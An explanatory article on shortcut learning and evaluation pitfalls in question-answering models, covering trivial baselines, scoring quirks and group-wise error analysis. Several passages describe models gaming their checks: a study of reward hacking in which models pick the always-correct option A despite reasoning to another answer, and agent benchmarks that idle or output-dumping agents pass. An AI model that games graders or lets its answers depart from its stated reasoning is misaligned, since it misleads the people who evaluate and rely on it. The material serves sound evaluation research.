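On Natural Questions, the position shortcut is clearly the easiest to learn. For BERT it takes 6.28 kbits over 4,000 questions, or about 1.6 bits per answer, compared with 3.1 for word matching and 2.9 for type. The ranking on SQuAD is less clear. BERT's results for position and word matching are close, given the standard deviation of 0.24 across the five word-matching runs. For RoBERTa the order is reversed, with word matching at 3.73 and position at 4.22.

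That reversal doesn't fit the direct competition, in which RoBERTa scored higher on position than on word matching on the same dataset. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may simply be better than BERT at learning word matching. Even so, the ease of learning a cue on its own evidently doesn't settle which one a model picks up when both are present. (They also plotted the loss around models that use each shortcut. The loss was generally lower and flatter around the position shortcut, but the plots cover only two random directions among millions of parameters.)

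Competing cues rarely all predict the training answers perfectly in ordinary data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a cue predicts the label from how available it is to the model, and varies both in artificial classification tasks. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer was enough to make a network rely too much on the more available cue and too little on the more predictive one. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut that is less accurate than the intended solution.

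### How many counterexamples it takes

An obvious remedy is to add anti-shortcut examples to the training data. To find out how many are needed, Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share of anti-shortcut examples from 0 to 100%, separately for each shortcut. For position, the scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions became equal at a share of 70%, and beyond that the score on shortcut questions got worse. For word matching and type, the score stayed higher on shortcut questions than on anti-shortcut questions at almost every share.

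The 70% figure helps explain why Ko and colleagues found almost no position gap when they trained BERT on all of SQuAD 1.1. The model scored 88.7 on answers in the first sentence and 88.6 on the rest. In the full training set, 68% of answers (59,336 of 87,599) are outside the first sentence, which is close to the mix that made the scores equal in the smaller experiment.

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the fewer counterexamples it takes to get rid of it. This seems to contradict earlier work by Lovering and colleagues on simple grammatical tasks, where it took more counterexamples to get rid of cues that were easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises that work as showing that a cue's influence can be predicted from how extractable it is after pretraining and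 how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide.

The two studies use different targets, however. Lovering and colleagues looked for a low error on anti-shortcut examples, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut examples. Equal scores may be unrealistic for word matching and answer type, because a question that repeats the words of the answer sentence is easier for a careful reader too, and so is a passage that names only one person. A model that used no shortcut could still show a gap, so the failure to close it is weak evidence that more counterexamples don't help.

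### Two versions of the same question

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a challenging version and a shortcut version from the same SQuAD question. The challenging version requires a model to recognise a paraphrase. The shortcut version can be solved that way too, but also with a simpler trick.

One of their two datasets tests the type shortcut. The researchers first reworded each question by machine-translating it from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English. They kept a question only if at most a quarter of its content words also appeared in the answer sentence. For the shortcut version, they deleted the sentences that mention other entities of the right type. For example, one question asks when Martin Luther graduated, and the passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree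 in 1506. Once the first date is removed, a model can answer correctly just by finding a date.

The other dataset tests word matching. Its shortcut version contains both the original answer sentence, which repeats most of the question's words, and a paraphrase of it. The challenging version has only the paraphrase. The two datasets have 6,306 and 7,562 training pairs. In a hand check of 80 questions, 76 were answerable, and the intended shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut versions.

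Lai and colleagues then varied the share of shortcut versions in the training data from 0 to 90%. On the type dataset, BiDAF's F1 on challenging questions fell from 69 to 55, while its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. BERT scored higher overall but showed the same decline, and both models also showed it on the word-matching dataset.

The models learned the shortcut first, even when most of the training data required recognising paraphrases. With 90% shortcut questions, BiDAF's score on shortcut versions rose sharply in the first 300 steps and then stayed at about 85, while its score on challenging versions hardly changed for the next 800 steps. With 10% shortcut questions, the gap between the two scores still opened early and peaked at 27 points, but then narrowed to 24 as the score on challenging versions rose above 60.

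The shortcut versions were also easier to learn on their own. When BERT trained on only one version of 1,000 question pairs, it reached an F1 of 90 on the training data after 250 steps with the shortcut versions and after 350 with the challenging ones. When the researchers masked part of BERT's last layer, 96 of the layer's 768 numbers were enough for an F1 of 91 with the shortcut versions, whereas the challenging versions took 384.

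The loss function helps explain why the training mix matters so much. Suppose a model has learned the type shortcut and gives the correct start position a probability of 0.98 on shortcut questions and 0.5 on challenging questions, where two names match the expected type. A shortcut question then contributes a loss of 0.02 and a challenging question 0.69. If 10% of the questions are challenging, learning to read them properly can lower the average loss by at most 0.07. If 90% are challenging, the maximum reduction is nine times larger, at 0.62.

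On the type dataset, both models did much better on shortcut versions even after training on challenging versions alone. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing, since picking any entity of the right type is often correct when the passage has two and always correct when it has one. They therefore made another dataset with randomly replaced entities, so that the answer to a "who" question could be "America". After training on challenging questions alone, the models now did about equally well on both versions, so the type shortcut had evidently survived in the original challenging questions, which were designed to exclude it. Adding shortcut questions to the training still widened the gap between the two versions.

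### A symbol planted beside the answer

The cues in the experiments so far occur naturally in text, but Li, Liu and Gao (2023) planted one in *Make Text Unlearnable*. They wanted people to be able to publish text that others could not use to train a model, so they looked for small changes that make the training loss fall quickly without the model learning anything useful.

Li and colleagues used a search program to replace one word in each passage with whichever word most reduced a BiDAF model's loss. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, the program always replaced a word next to the answer, and five replacement words accounted for 98% of the cases. In effect, the best way to make the task trivial was to mark the answer. Li and colleagues then dropped the search and inserted a fixed symbol beside each answer in the training passages.

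RoBERTa fine-tuned on these marked passages did poorly on ordinary ones, which have no symbol. The researchers also tried marking only 80% of the SQuAD training questions. Adding the marked questions to the other 20% lowered the test score by 9%, even though every answer was correct and the passages were otherwise unchanged. Adding the same questions without the symbol raised the score by 12%.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the gradient shrinking. Once the model predicts the answer from the symbol with near certainty, the loss and its gradient are close to 0, so training stops changing the model. They confirmed this for BERT on movie reviews with a symbol that marked the sentiment, where the gradients nearly vanished after about 250 steps. They don't report the same measurement for question answering, but the losses for the answer's start and end positions have the same form.

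Developers could accidentally leave a symbol that marks the answer in the training passages, such as an annotation tool's highlighting code. If the test passages also contain these codes, the model will score almost perfectly.

However, models don't always learn to rely on a cue that perfectly predicts the answer in training. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice maths problems, with the correct option always in position A. They then tested the models on 135 problems with shuffled options. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models remained highly accurate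 after the same biased training.

A model can learn the shortcut even when it can already solve the problems. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 82% right after training on shuffled options but only 31% after the biased training. Some models also worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this happened in 19% of cases according to a check of the final number in the reasoning, and in 66% according to a language model judge, so it clearly happens but its frequency is uncertain.

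### From biased data to full datasets

A biased-training experiment can show that a model is able to learn a shortcut and, if several compete, which one it learns more readily, but not whether a model trained on the full dataset uses that shortcut. Answer position is the clearest example. Scores fell from 85.1 to 37.5 under biased training, yet BERT trained on all of SQuAD 1.1 shows no position gap, and ordinary SQuAD models don't neglect everything after the first sentence.

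Small training sets are another reason for caution. Shinoda and colleagues had at most a few thousand questions that a single shortcut solves, and a model trained on so few may learn a simple rule that it would not keep using if trained on 87,599 questions. A random sample of the same size, such as Ko and colleagues used, controls for the overall loss in accuracy but can't show what the biased model would have learned from more data.

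Experiments that train models on biased data are more informative about datasets that are also skewed. If 95% of the answers in a company's documents are in the opening paragraph, the results of Ko and colleagues are close to a forecast of how a model trained on those documents will behave. Developers can check for this skew before training by running the rules over their training labels and counting the anti-shortcut examples.

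The more direct way to test an existing model is to group the test questions using the rules and compare the model's scores across the groups. *Think Twice* (2023) does this for question answering models trained in the ordinary way and finds that models trained on different datasets often depend on the same cues to a similar degree. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) uses this method on five cues, including the length of the answer and its distance from the question's words. All these comparisons only cover cues that someone has thought of and can write a rule for.

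Ordinary training can also teach a model something between a shortcut and reading. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) fine-tuned five encoders on questions that compare two things, such as which of two films came out earlier. They measured which words influenced the answer and checked whether it changed correctly when they replaced "earlier" with "later". The larger encoders were more likely to use the relevant words, but even they had trouble with new kinds of examples. The researchers conclude that these models had learned particular word patterns rather than the general idea of a comparison. On questions that require working out whom a pronoun refers to, larger encoders were no more likely to use the right information.

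## What trivial answers score on a test set

Before investigating which cue a model has learned, developers can check how well trivial predictors score on the same test, which takes a few minutes and no training. They write a file of predictions for each one (always the empty answer, always the word "the", the first sentence of the passage, the whole passage) and run the same scoring script on these files as on the model's output. An F1 of 70 is impressive if the best trivial predictor gets 15, but it is no evidence of reading ability if that predictor also gets 70.

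A trivial predictor has to be scored on the same test set and with the same script as the model, because its score can change by tens of points with the mix of questions, and also with how the script compares strings.

### The share of answerable questions and the overall score

Take a test set of $n$ questions, of which a share $a$ is answerable. Let $H$ be the model's average score on the answerable questions and $N$ its average score on the unanswerable ones, both out of 100. The answerable questions contribute $a n H$ points and the others $(1-a)\,n N$. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the overall score:

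$$S = aH + (1-a)N$$

This holds for both exact match and F1, since both are averages over questions. The always-empty rule has $H = 0$ and $N = 100$, so its overall score is $100(1-a)$, the percentage of unanswerable questions.

On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 4,332 of 8,862 questions are unanswerable, and Rajpurkar and colleagues report that a baseline that always abstains scores 48.9 F1. The best system they tested in 2018 scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5, so the system's score was closer to the baseline's than to the human score.

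The formula also gives a floor for $H$ when a paper reports only the overall score. Since $N$ can't exceed 100,

$$H \;\ge\; \frac{S - 100(1-a)}{a}.$$

The numerator is the model's lead over the always-empty rule, which is 17.4 points for the system that scored 66.3. Dividing by the answerable share of 0.511 gives 34, so the overall score shows only that the system averaged at least 34 F1 on answerable questions. The true figure may be much higher, but finding it requires separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions.

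### When a reader loses to the empty answer

Suppose only 10% of the questions are answerable. The always-empty rule scores 90. A model that reads fairly well, with $H = 75$ and $N = 90$, scores

$$0.1 \times 75 + 0.9 \times 90 = 88.5,$$

which is 1.5 points less. In a set of 1,000 questions, this model earns 75 points on the 100 answerable ones, where the rule earns nothing. But it also returns a wrong span for 90 of the 900 unanswerable ones, and each of those costs a full point.

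In general, a reader beats the rule if $aH + (1-a)N > 100(1-a)$, or, rearranged,

$$\frac{H}{100 - N} > \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

The left-hand side is 75/10, or 7.5, and the right-hand side, the number of unanswerable questions for each answerable one, is 9, so the reader scores lower than the rule. It would score higher with $N$ above 91.7, or with $H$ above 90. Even a model that answered every answerable question perfectly would score lower than the rule if it returned a span for more than one in nine of the unanswerable questions.

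The table gives the scores of this same reader on test sets with different mixes.

| Answerable share | Reader ($H = 75$, $N = 90$) | Always empty | Lead of the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5 | 50 | 32.5 |
| 30% | 85.5 | 70 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 88.5 | 90 | −1.5 |
| 5% | 89.25 | 95 | −5.75 |

As answers become rarer, the reader's lead disappears, but its overall score rises because $N$ is higher than $H$ and counts for more. Someone who compared only the left-hand scores would conclude that the reader does best on the last test set. Its lead reaches zero when 11.8% of the questions are answerable.

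The reader is still more useful than the always-empty rule to a person who searches documents for answers, because the reader earns 75 points for the answers it finds and the rule finds none. If the rule has the higher overall score, that score is the wrong measure for this purpose and for tuning a threshold.

### What the scoring script counts as empty

A model can collapse to a fixed token instead of the empty answer, and the official SQuAD 2.0 script may give it the same score as a model that always abstains. Hugging Face's copy of the script turns any answer made up only of articles and punctuation into an empty one, so a model that returns "the" for every question gets $H = 0$ and $N = 100$, which gives it 48.9 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set.

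The clean-up deletes only ASCII punctuation marks, so a long dash or a curly quotation mark remains and counts as a wrong answer. Two equally broken models could therefore score 48.9 and 0, if one always answered with a full stop and the other with a long dash.

The clean-up also affects references. If an answerable question asks for a blood group and its only reference is "A", the clean-up leaves nothing of that reference, so the script discards it and substitutes an empty string, as it does for unanswerable questions. The empty answer then scores 1 and "group A" scores 0. Developers who use the script on their own data may find that the always-empty rule scores slightly above 0 on their answerable questions, and single-letter answers are the first thing to check for.

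The script can optionally search for the best threshold. The user supplies the model's probability that each question is unanswerable, and the script sorts the questions by it. The search starts from the score for leaving every question unanswered and keeps the highest total it finds, so the "best" scores it prints are never lower than the always-empty rule's, however bad the model is.

The search uses the model's raw output, so it counts "the" on an unanswerable question as wrong, while the ordinary score counts it as right. The best score is normally at least as high as the ordinary score, because the search includes the option of answering every question. If the best score is lower, the clean-up must be emptying some of the model's outputs. Developers who don't have the probabilities can find the same fault by counting the distinct raw outputs.

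### Contracts, where most clauses are absent

In real document collections, the share of questions that have an answer can be far lower than in SQuAD 2.0. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 510 commercial contracts in which law students, supervised by lawyers, marked the clauses that a reviewer would want to see. The clauses fall into 41 categories, such as the renewal term or a ban on disparaging the other party. For each contract and category, the model receives a short question and must return the matching text, or nothing if the contract has no such clause.

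The marked text for a single category makes up about 0.25% of a contract on average. When Hendrycks and colleagues cut the contracts into windows, more than 99% of the windows contained nothing relevant. They report that models trained normally on these windows typically learned to return the empty span every time, so they gave the empty windows less weight in training. A model that always returns the empty span would score above 99% when averaged over all windows.

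The imbalance is smaller over whole contracts. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30% of the contract-question pairs in its test set have a matching clause. Always giving the empty answer would be right for the other 70%.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose measures based on precision and recall because of this imbalance. Recall is the share of the marked clauses that the model finds, and precision is the share of its highlighted passages that match a marked clause. They count a match if at least half of the distinct words in the two texts combined appear in both. They ignore empty predictions, so correct abstentions earn nothing and the always-empty rule has a recall of 0.

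They then lower the confidence threshold for a prediction until the model finds 80% of the clauses, and measure precision there. The best encoder, DeBERTa-xlarge, had a precision of 44.0%, and the smaller BERT had 8.2%. A lawyer would have to read about 1.3 irrelevant passages for every relevant one with DeBERTa, and about 11 with BERT. At 90% recall, DeBERTa's precision was 17.8%, and the other nine models had a precision of 0.

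Liu and colleagues tested 19 language models, released up to about mid-2025, on the same test set. They scored the models with the classification version of F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over all the questions, and with F2, which gives recall more weight. They also report how often each model answered "no related clause" when there was one. GPT-4.1 did this for 7% of the questions that had a clause, and a compressed version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters did it for 31%. The always-empty rule would do it for 100% and have an F1 of 0.

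But these measures have a trivial predictor of their own. Liu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it fully covers the marked clause, and they count a false positive only if the contract has no such clause. Returning the entire contract every time would be correct for all the questions with a clause and wrong for all the others. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.3, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 1}{0.3 + 1} = 0.46, \qquad F_2 = \frac{5 \times 0.3 \times 1}{4 \times 0.3 + 1} = 0.68.$$

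Nine of the 19 models have a lower F1 than a baseline that returns the entire contract, and the highest F2 of any model is 0.678. Liu and colleagues don't report this baseline, but its scores follow from their definitions. It would score low on their separate measure of word overlap, because a single clause is a small part of a contract. The matching rule that Hendrycks and colleagues use wouldn't count an entire contract as a match. A panel of trivial predictors therefore needs at least one that returns too much text as well as one that never answers.

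It is also possible to use a measure on which every constant rule scores 0. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, who build programs that judge the work of AI agents, score their verdicts with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement with the labels and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. In question answering, kappa can measure the decision whether to answer at all. Take 1,000 questions, 100 of them answerable, and a model that returns a span for 90 of the answerable and 90 of the unanswerable ones. It makes the right decision in 90% of cases, and so does the always-empty rule. For the rule, chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. For the model, chance agreement is $0.18 \times 0.1 + 0.82 \times 0.9 = 0.756$, and its kappa is 0.59. Kappa doesn't measure whether the spans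 are right, so it can only supplement $H$.

### Training with half of the input

All the predictors so far are fixed rules, which only cover regularities that somebody has thought of. A partial-input baseline is a model that developers train on the same data after removing or scrambling the question or the passage. If it still does well, the dataset contains regularities that make part of the input unnecessary, even if nobody has identified them. Each variant needs a full training run, so these baselines come after the fixed rules.

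Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did this for five datasets with models current at the time. For the passage-only version, they kept each passage with its answer and assigned the questions at random. For the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words. They placed the candidate answers at random positions among these words so that models that have to select an answer from the passage could still do so. For SQuAD, the candidates were the answers to all the questions about the original passage.

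Their SQuAD figures are F1 scores, and the others are accuracies. In CNN and Who-did-What, the answer is a name missing from a sentence about a news story. In the Children's Book Test, it is a word missing from the sentence that follows a 20-sentence extract. bAbI consists of stories generated from templates.

| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
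| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 39 | 22 | 60 |

When predicting missing verbs, the model did slightly better without the story than with it. On the third bAbI task, it did much better without the question, so its 39% score with the full input can't be evidence that it related the question to the story. A researcher who saw only the full-input scores would have no reason to suspect either result.

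A high partial-input score shows that the data allow a model to score well from part of the input, but a particular model may still use all of it. A model that scores 74.9 on the names in the Children's Book Test could get two thirds of that score from the wording of the question alone, or it could use the story every time. One way to narrow this down is to test the trained model, without retraining it, on questions shuffled among the passages. If its score hardly changes, it wasn't using the questions. A large drop is harder to interpret, because mismatched inputs are unlike the training data.

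The baseline also depends on the model that produces it. A network called the Gated Attention Reader scored the 50.6 for names, while a simpler memory network scored only 29.1 with the same question-only data. A low score may only reflect a weak model, so these scores are lower bounds on what is possible with the same data.

A low score from a model that sees only the question or only the passage doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Kaushik and Lipton concluded from the scores of 4.0 and 14.8 that SQuAD was unusually well designed, but Shinoda and colleagues and Lai and colleagues later found that it contains both the word-matching shortcut and the shortcut of picking the only date for a "when" question. A partial-input baseline can't use either one, because each requires both the question and the passage. Most of the shortcuts that matter in span extraction also combine the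 two inputs superficially, so these baselines can't detect them.

On a dataset with unanswerable questions, these baselines should also be compared with the score for always giving the empty answer. A question-only model trained on SQuAD 2.0 could score 49 this way without learning anything from the questions. Only a score above 49 would be evidence that crowdworkers phrase unanswerable questions differently from answerable ones.

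Kaushik and Lipton recommend that papers report both baselines when they introduce a dataset and when they later claim an improvement on it. Many new designs at the time were meant to match questions to passages better, but without the baselines, a higher score could equally come from better guessing from the passage alone. Kaushik and Lipton also suspected that authors had little incentive to include figures that make a new dataset look easy.

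### Agents that do nothing

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right outcome is to change nothing. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks, just as the always-empty rule gets unanswerable questions right.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used tests of AI agents. In one, τ-bench, the agent plays a customer service representative and can change a company's database. The grading program compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and decline. An agent that does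 nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so the grading program gives it full marks.

An agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. By the score formula, it could have passed anywhere from 0 to 56% of the airline tasks where doing nothing fails. Counting only tasks that an agent solves in every one of several attempts doesn't lower the idle agent's 38%, because it does the same thing each time.

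Zhu and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme, an agent that prints the whole database in its reply. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because it gets the same credit for leaving the database unchanged and its printout contains the required text.

The problem persists in a successor, τ²-bench. Zhang and colleagues ran an idle agent on 146 of its airline and banking tasks. In 24 of them, all airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. For 23 of those, the grading program checks only the database, so the idle agent gets full marks. The idle agent failed all 72 tasks they examined in two other collections, Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, where the agent has to produce working files.

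Rejecting the idle agent is a minimal test of a grading program. On another 33 of the 146 tasks, the program rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one slightly wrong attempt, such as one missing a required step. On average, it rejected only 53% of these slightly wrong attempts.

The official tests for one TB-Science task check that a placeholder program fails, a safeguard that would also suit question answering. The agent has to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, and the placeholder, which is included in the starting files, returns the centre of the plate for any input. When Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent write its own test for the task, that test checked only that the answer was a valid point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder.

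Removing the tasks in which nothing should happen would let another trivial strategy score well. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that monitor a website or an inbox and report when a given event occurs. An agent could pass many such tasks by waiting until shortly before the end and then reporting the event, whether or not it had happened. To discourage this, the benchmark includes 20 tasks with no event, which an agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 similarly discourage systems from always giving an answer.

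Zhu and colleagues propose a checklist for new benchmarks that includes publishing the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. They demonstrate this with BIRD, a test in which a model translates questions into database queries, and report that an agent that does nothing scores 0%.

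## Splitting the overall score to find hidden failures

A model can have a higher average score than every trivial predictor and still fail badly on one kind of question, because good results on the other questions make up for the failures.

Two models can both have an F1 of 74 on a test set in which half the questions are answerable, even if Model A scores 74 on each half while Model B scores 52 on the answerable questions and 96 on the unanswerable ones. To see what a user would get from each, suppose there are 2,000 questions and the spans each model returns for answerable questions have an average F1 of 80.

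| Output | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Span for an answerable question | 925 | 650 |
| Empty answer to an answerable question | 75 | 350 |
| Span for an unanswerable question | 260 | 40 |
| Empty answer to an unanswerable question | 740 | 960 |

Model B's empty answers are wrong in 350 of 1,310 cases (27%), compared with 9% for Model A. A lawyer who used Model B to check whether contracts contain a termination clause would miss more than a third of the clauses. But only 6% of Model B's spans are for questions that have no answer, compared with 22% of Model A's, so Model B is the better choice for a program that copies answers into a database unchecked.

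The tie also depends on the mix of questions. If 90% were answerable, Model A would still score 74, but Model B would drop to 56.4. Model B may be fixable without retraining, since a threshold that is too high produces the same pattern.

### Looking at the outputs first

The easiest check is to count the empty answers before scoring the outputs. In the example, Model A gives the empty answer to 41% of the questions and Model B to 66%, when the correct share is 50%. A large mismatch suggests a problem, but a match is only weak evidence that the model can tell which questions to leave unanswered, because a model that abstained on a random half of them would also match.

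Counting the distinct answers reveals a complete collapse, as it does during training. A partial collapse will usually show up in a list of the twenty most common answers, since questions about hundreds of different passages should rarely have the same answer.

Developers can then plot where the model's spans start and compare this with where the reference answers start. Leaving out empty answers keeps the other positions readable, since empty answers all sit at position 0 and would dwarf the rest. About a third of the answers in the SQuAD 1.1 development set are in the first sentence, so a model that starts 60% of its spans there is biased towards openings. It helps to plot positions by both token and sentence, because a model that keeps starting at the same token produces a spike in the token plot, while a bias towards the first sentence spreads over twenty or thirty tokens and is easy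 to miss there. For long documents, a third plot of positions within the input window can show whether the model is biased towards the window's edges.

Two histograms can match even if every answer is in the wrong place, so these plots can only reveal gross failures. But the model's histogram needs no reference answers, so developers can keep plotting it after release. If the share of empty answers jumps from 40% to 70% in a week, either the documents have changed or something in the program has broken.

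### Scores by group, with the worst one reported

The next step after the histograms is to score answerable and unanswerable questions separately. For the answerable ones, counting empty answers and wrong spans separately, as in the table, is useful because a lower threshold can help with empty answers but not with wrong spans.

The next split separates shortcut from anti-shortcut examples, using fixed rules like those of Shinoda and colleagues. These rules need a reference answer, so they apply only to answerable questions. Unanswerable questions can be split by whether the passage contains anything of the type the question asks for. A model that abstains only when it finds no such candidate will do very well on the questions without one and very badly on the questions with one.

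*Think Twice* shows how to measure the gap between two groups without mistaking noise for a difference. Its method draws 800 questions at random from each group, scores them, and repeats this 100 times. If $L$ and $U$ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a group's scores, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\; L_1 - U_2,\; L_2 - U_1).$$

Suppose exact match ranges from 82 to 87 on the shortcut examples and from 70 to 76 on the anti-shortcut examples. The gap between the ranges is 82 − 76 = 6 points, although the averages are about 11 points apart, so the method errs toward understating a real difference rather than reporting a false one. Developers with small groups should draw as many questions as the group contains, because drawing 800 times from a group of 100 would make its score look much more certain than it is.

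The gap can shrink even when a model gets worse. If the old version of a model scored 85 on shortcut examples and 60 on anti-shortcut examples, and the new version scores 70 and 55, the gap has fallen from 25 points to 15 but both scores have dropped. *Think Twice* therefore reports the worse group's score along with the gap. Reporting the worst group's score next to the overall average would also have distinguished Model A, whose worst group scored 74, from Model B, whose worst group scored 52.

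Some groups of questions are harder for people too. SQuAD has answers from several annotators for its development questions, so *Think Twice* scores the annotators against each other on the same groups. Of the seven features it covers, only answer length made a considerable difference to people, probably because it is harder to agree on where a long answer begins and ends. Most models had about the same gap on this feature as the annotators, so a low score on long answers is poor evidence of a shortcut. *Think Twice* also tests two language models that the researchers did not fine-tune. Flan-T5 came close to the human level on average, but T0 had larger gaps than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD, even though its training had excluded SQuAD.

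### Easy and hard questions in twelve datasets

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara et al., 2018) splits the questions in 12 datasets into easy and hard, using BiDAF for datasets whose answers are text and the Gated Attention Reader for multiple choice. A question is hard if the right answer is not in the sentence that shares the most words with the question and the system scores zero when given only the question's first two tokens. All other questions are easy. For example, "Who designed the tower?" is easy if the system can find "Ellen Marsh" from "Who designed" alone.

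On SQuAD, BiDAF had an F1 of 25.0 when given only two tokens of each question, and 76% of the answers were in the sentence most similar to the question. By these two tests, 15.7% of the questions were hard. The table shows seven of the datasets. Rouge-L measures word overlap for free-form answers.

| Dataset | Measure | All questions | Hard questions | Share hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | F1 | 77.2 | 45.2 | 15.7% |
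| NewsQA (news stories) | F1 | 56.4 | 40.9 | 30.0% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | F1 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 59.8% |
| QAngaroo (database entries with a blank) | F1 | 49.3 | 2.6 | 36.9% |
| NarrativeQA (story summaries) | Rouge-L | 43.7 | 39.6 | 28.2% |
| RACE (English exams) | Accuracy | 42.7 | 23.5 | 58.8% |
| MCTest (children's stories) | Accuracy | 34.3 | 4.3 | 62.4% |

The SQuAD figures imply an F1 of about 83 on the easy questions. Raising BiDAF's F1 on the hard questions to that level would add only 6 points to its overall score, so researchers gain little on a leaderboard by working on them.

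The drops are partly an artefact of the split, though. MCTest has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, yet the hard questions score 4.3%. A model that ignores the question and picks the same option however much of the question it gets will be right on about 250 of 1,000 questions. All 250 count as easy because the model also got them right with two tokens, so its accuracy on the remaining questions is zero. Something similar happened with QAngaroo, where BiDAF's F1 was 47.5 with one token of the query and 49.3 with all of it. The 2.6 on the hard questions there confirms that the system hardly uses the rest of the query, but it doesn't measure how difficult the questions are. Splits based on fixed rules or a different model's failures don't have this problem.

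Hard questions may also be faulty. Sugawara and colleagues inspected 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset without knowing which were easy and which were hard. In SQuAD, 13% of the hard questions were ambiguous, compared with 3% of the easy ones. In QAngaroo, the passage did not contain enough information to answer 43% of the hard questions. A typical ambiguous question, from NewsQA, asks for the name of a flight. The reference answer is "93", so "Flight 93" does not count as an exact match.

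They also recorded the skill that each sound question requires. For SQuAD, matching words was enough for 13 of the 22 sound easy questions and 5 of the 23 sound hard ones, and the hard ones required outside knowledge more often. The pattern was similar in 10 of the 12 datasets, so the split is related to the reading skills that questions require. Still, the researchers advise against using the hard questions as a new test set because this filtering can introduce new biases.

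### Searching for groups nobody has named

To find new features to split by, researchers usually read some of the model's errors. *Errudite* (Wu et al., 2019) reviewed ten papers that did this and found that each examined 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Reading only errors is also misleading, because it doesn't show how often the model gets similar questions right.

The program Errudite lets a developer define a group of questions with a query, such as all questions longer than 20 tokens, and shows every question in the group, whether or not the model answered it correctly. In one example, the question asks who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*. The passage names several people, and BiDAF returned John Debney, who arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten developers who tried Errudite suspected that BiDAF had a general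 weakness with such distractors, which are other entities of the same type as the correct answer.

Wu and colleagues conclude that BiDAF isn't particularly worse on SQuAD when there are distractors. Exact match was 79% on all questions whose passage contains a distractor, compared with 68% on the whole development set and 80% on all questions whose answer is an entity. The error count alone seems to confirm the suspicion that distractors mislead the model, since a query for wrong answers of the same type as the reference found 192 errors, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors.

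That conclusion also requires the score on entity questions without distractors, because the 80% average includes questions that have them. A group should always be compared with the questions outside it. If nine in ten entity questions have a distractor, the model must score 89% on the remaining tenth for the average to be 80%, and the distractors would then lower the score by ten points.

Wu and colleagues also tested the cause directly. In each of the 192 errors, they replaced the distractor that BiDAF had returned with a "#" and ran the model again. It returned the right answer in 91 cases, another wrong answer in 56, and the "#" in 45. So the distractor was responsible for about half of these errors, and something else must have led the model to choose that position in the 45 cases where it returned the "#".

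Exact queries matter because people can interpret a verbal description of a group in many ways. The ten developers tried to reproduce the original BiDAF paper's category of errors with imprecise answer boundaries. One counted answers that were off by at most two tokens at either end, and another counted inexact answers with an F1 above 0.7. The developers were confident in their versions, but the share of all errors covered ranged from 13.8% to 45.2%, depending on the version.

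To write a query, a user must still suspect a particular failure, as *iSEA* (2022) points out, and several programs try to suggest where to look. iSEA searches for words and other features associated with a high error rate. *EvalTree* (2025) sorts a language model's test questions into a tree of skills and picks out the branches with statistically low scores. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a language model describes the first major mistake in every wrong answer and then merges the descriptions into categories. This method covers all the errors instead of a small sample, but it ignores correct answers, so it can't tell a weakness from a kind of question that is merely common.

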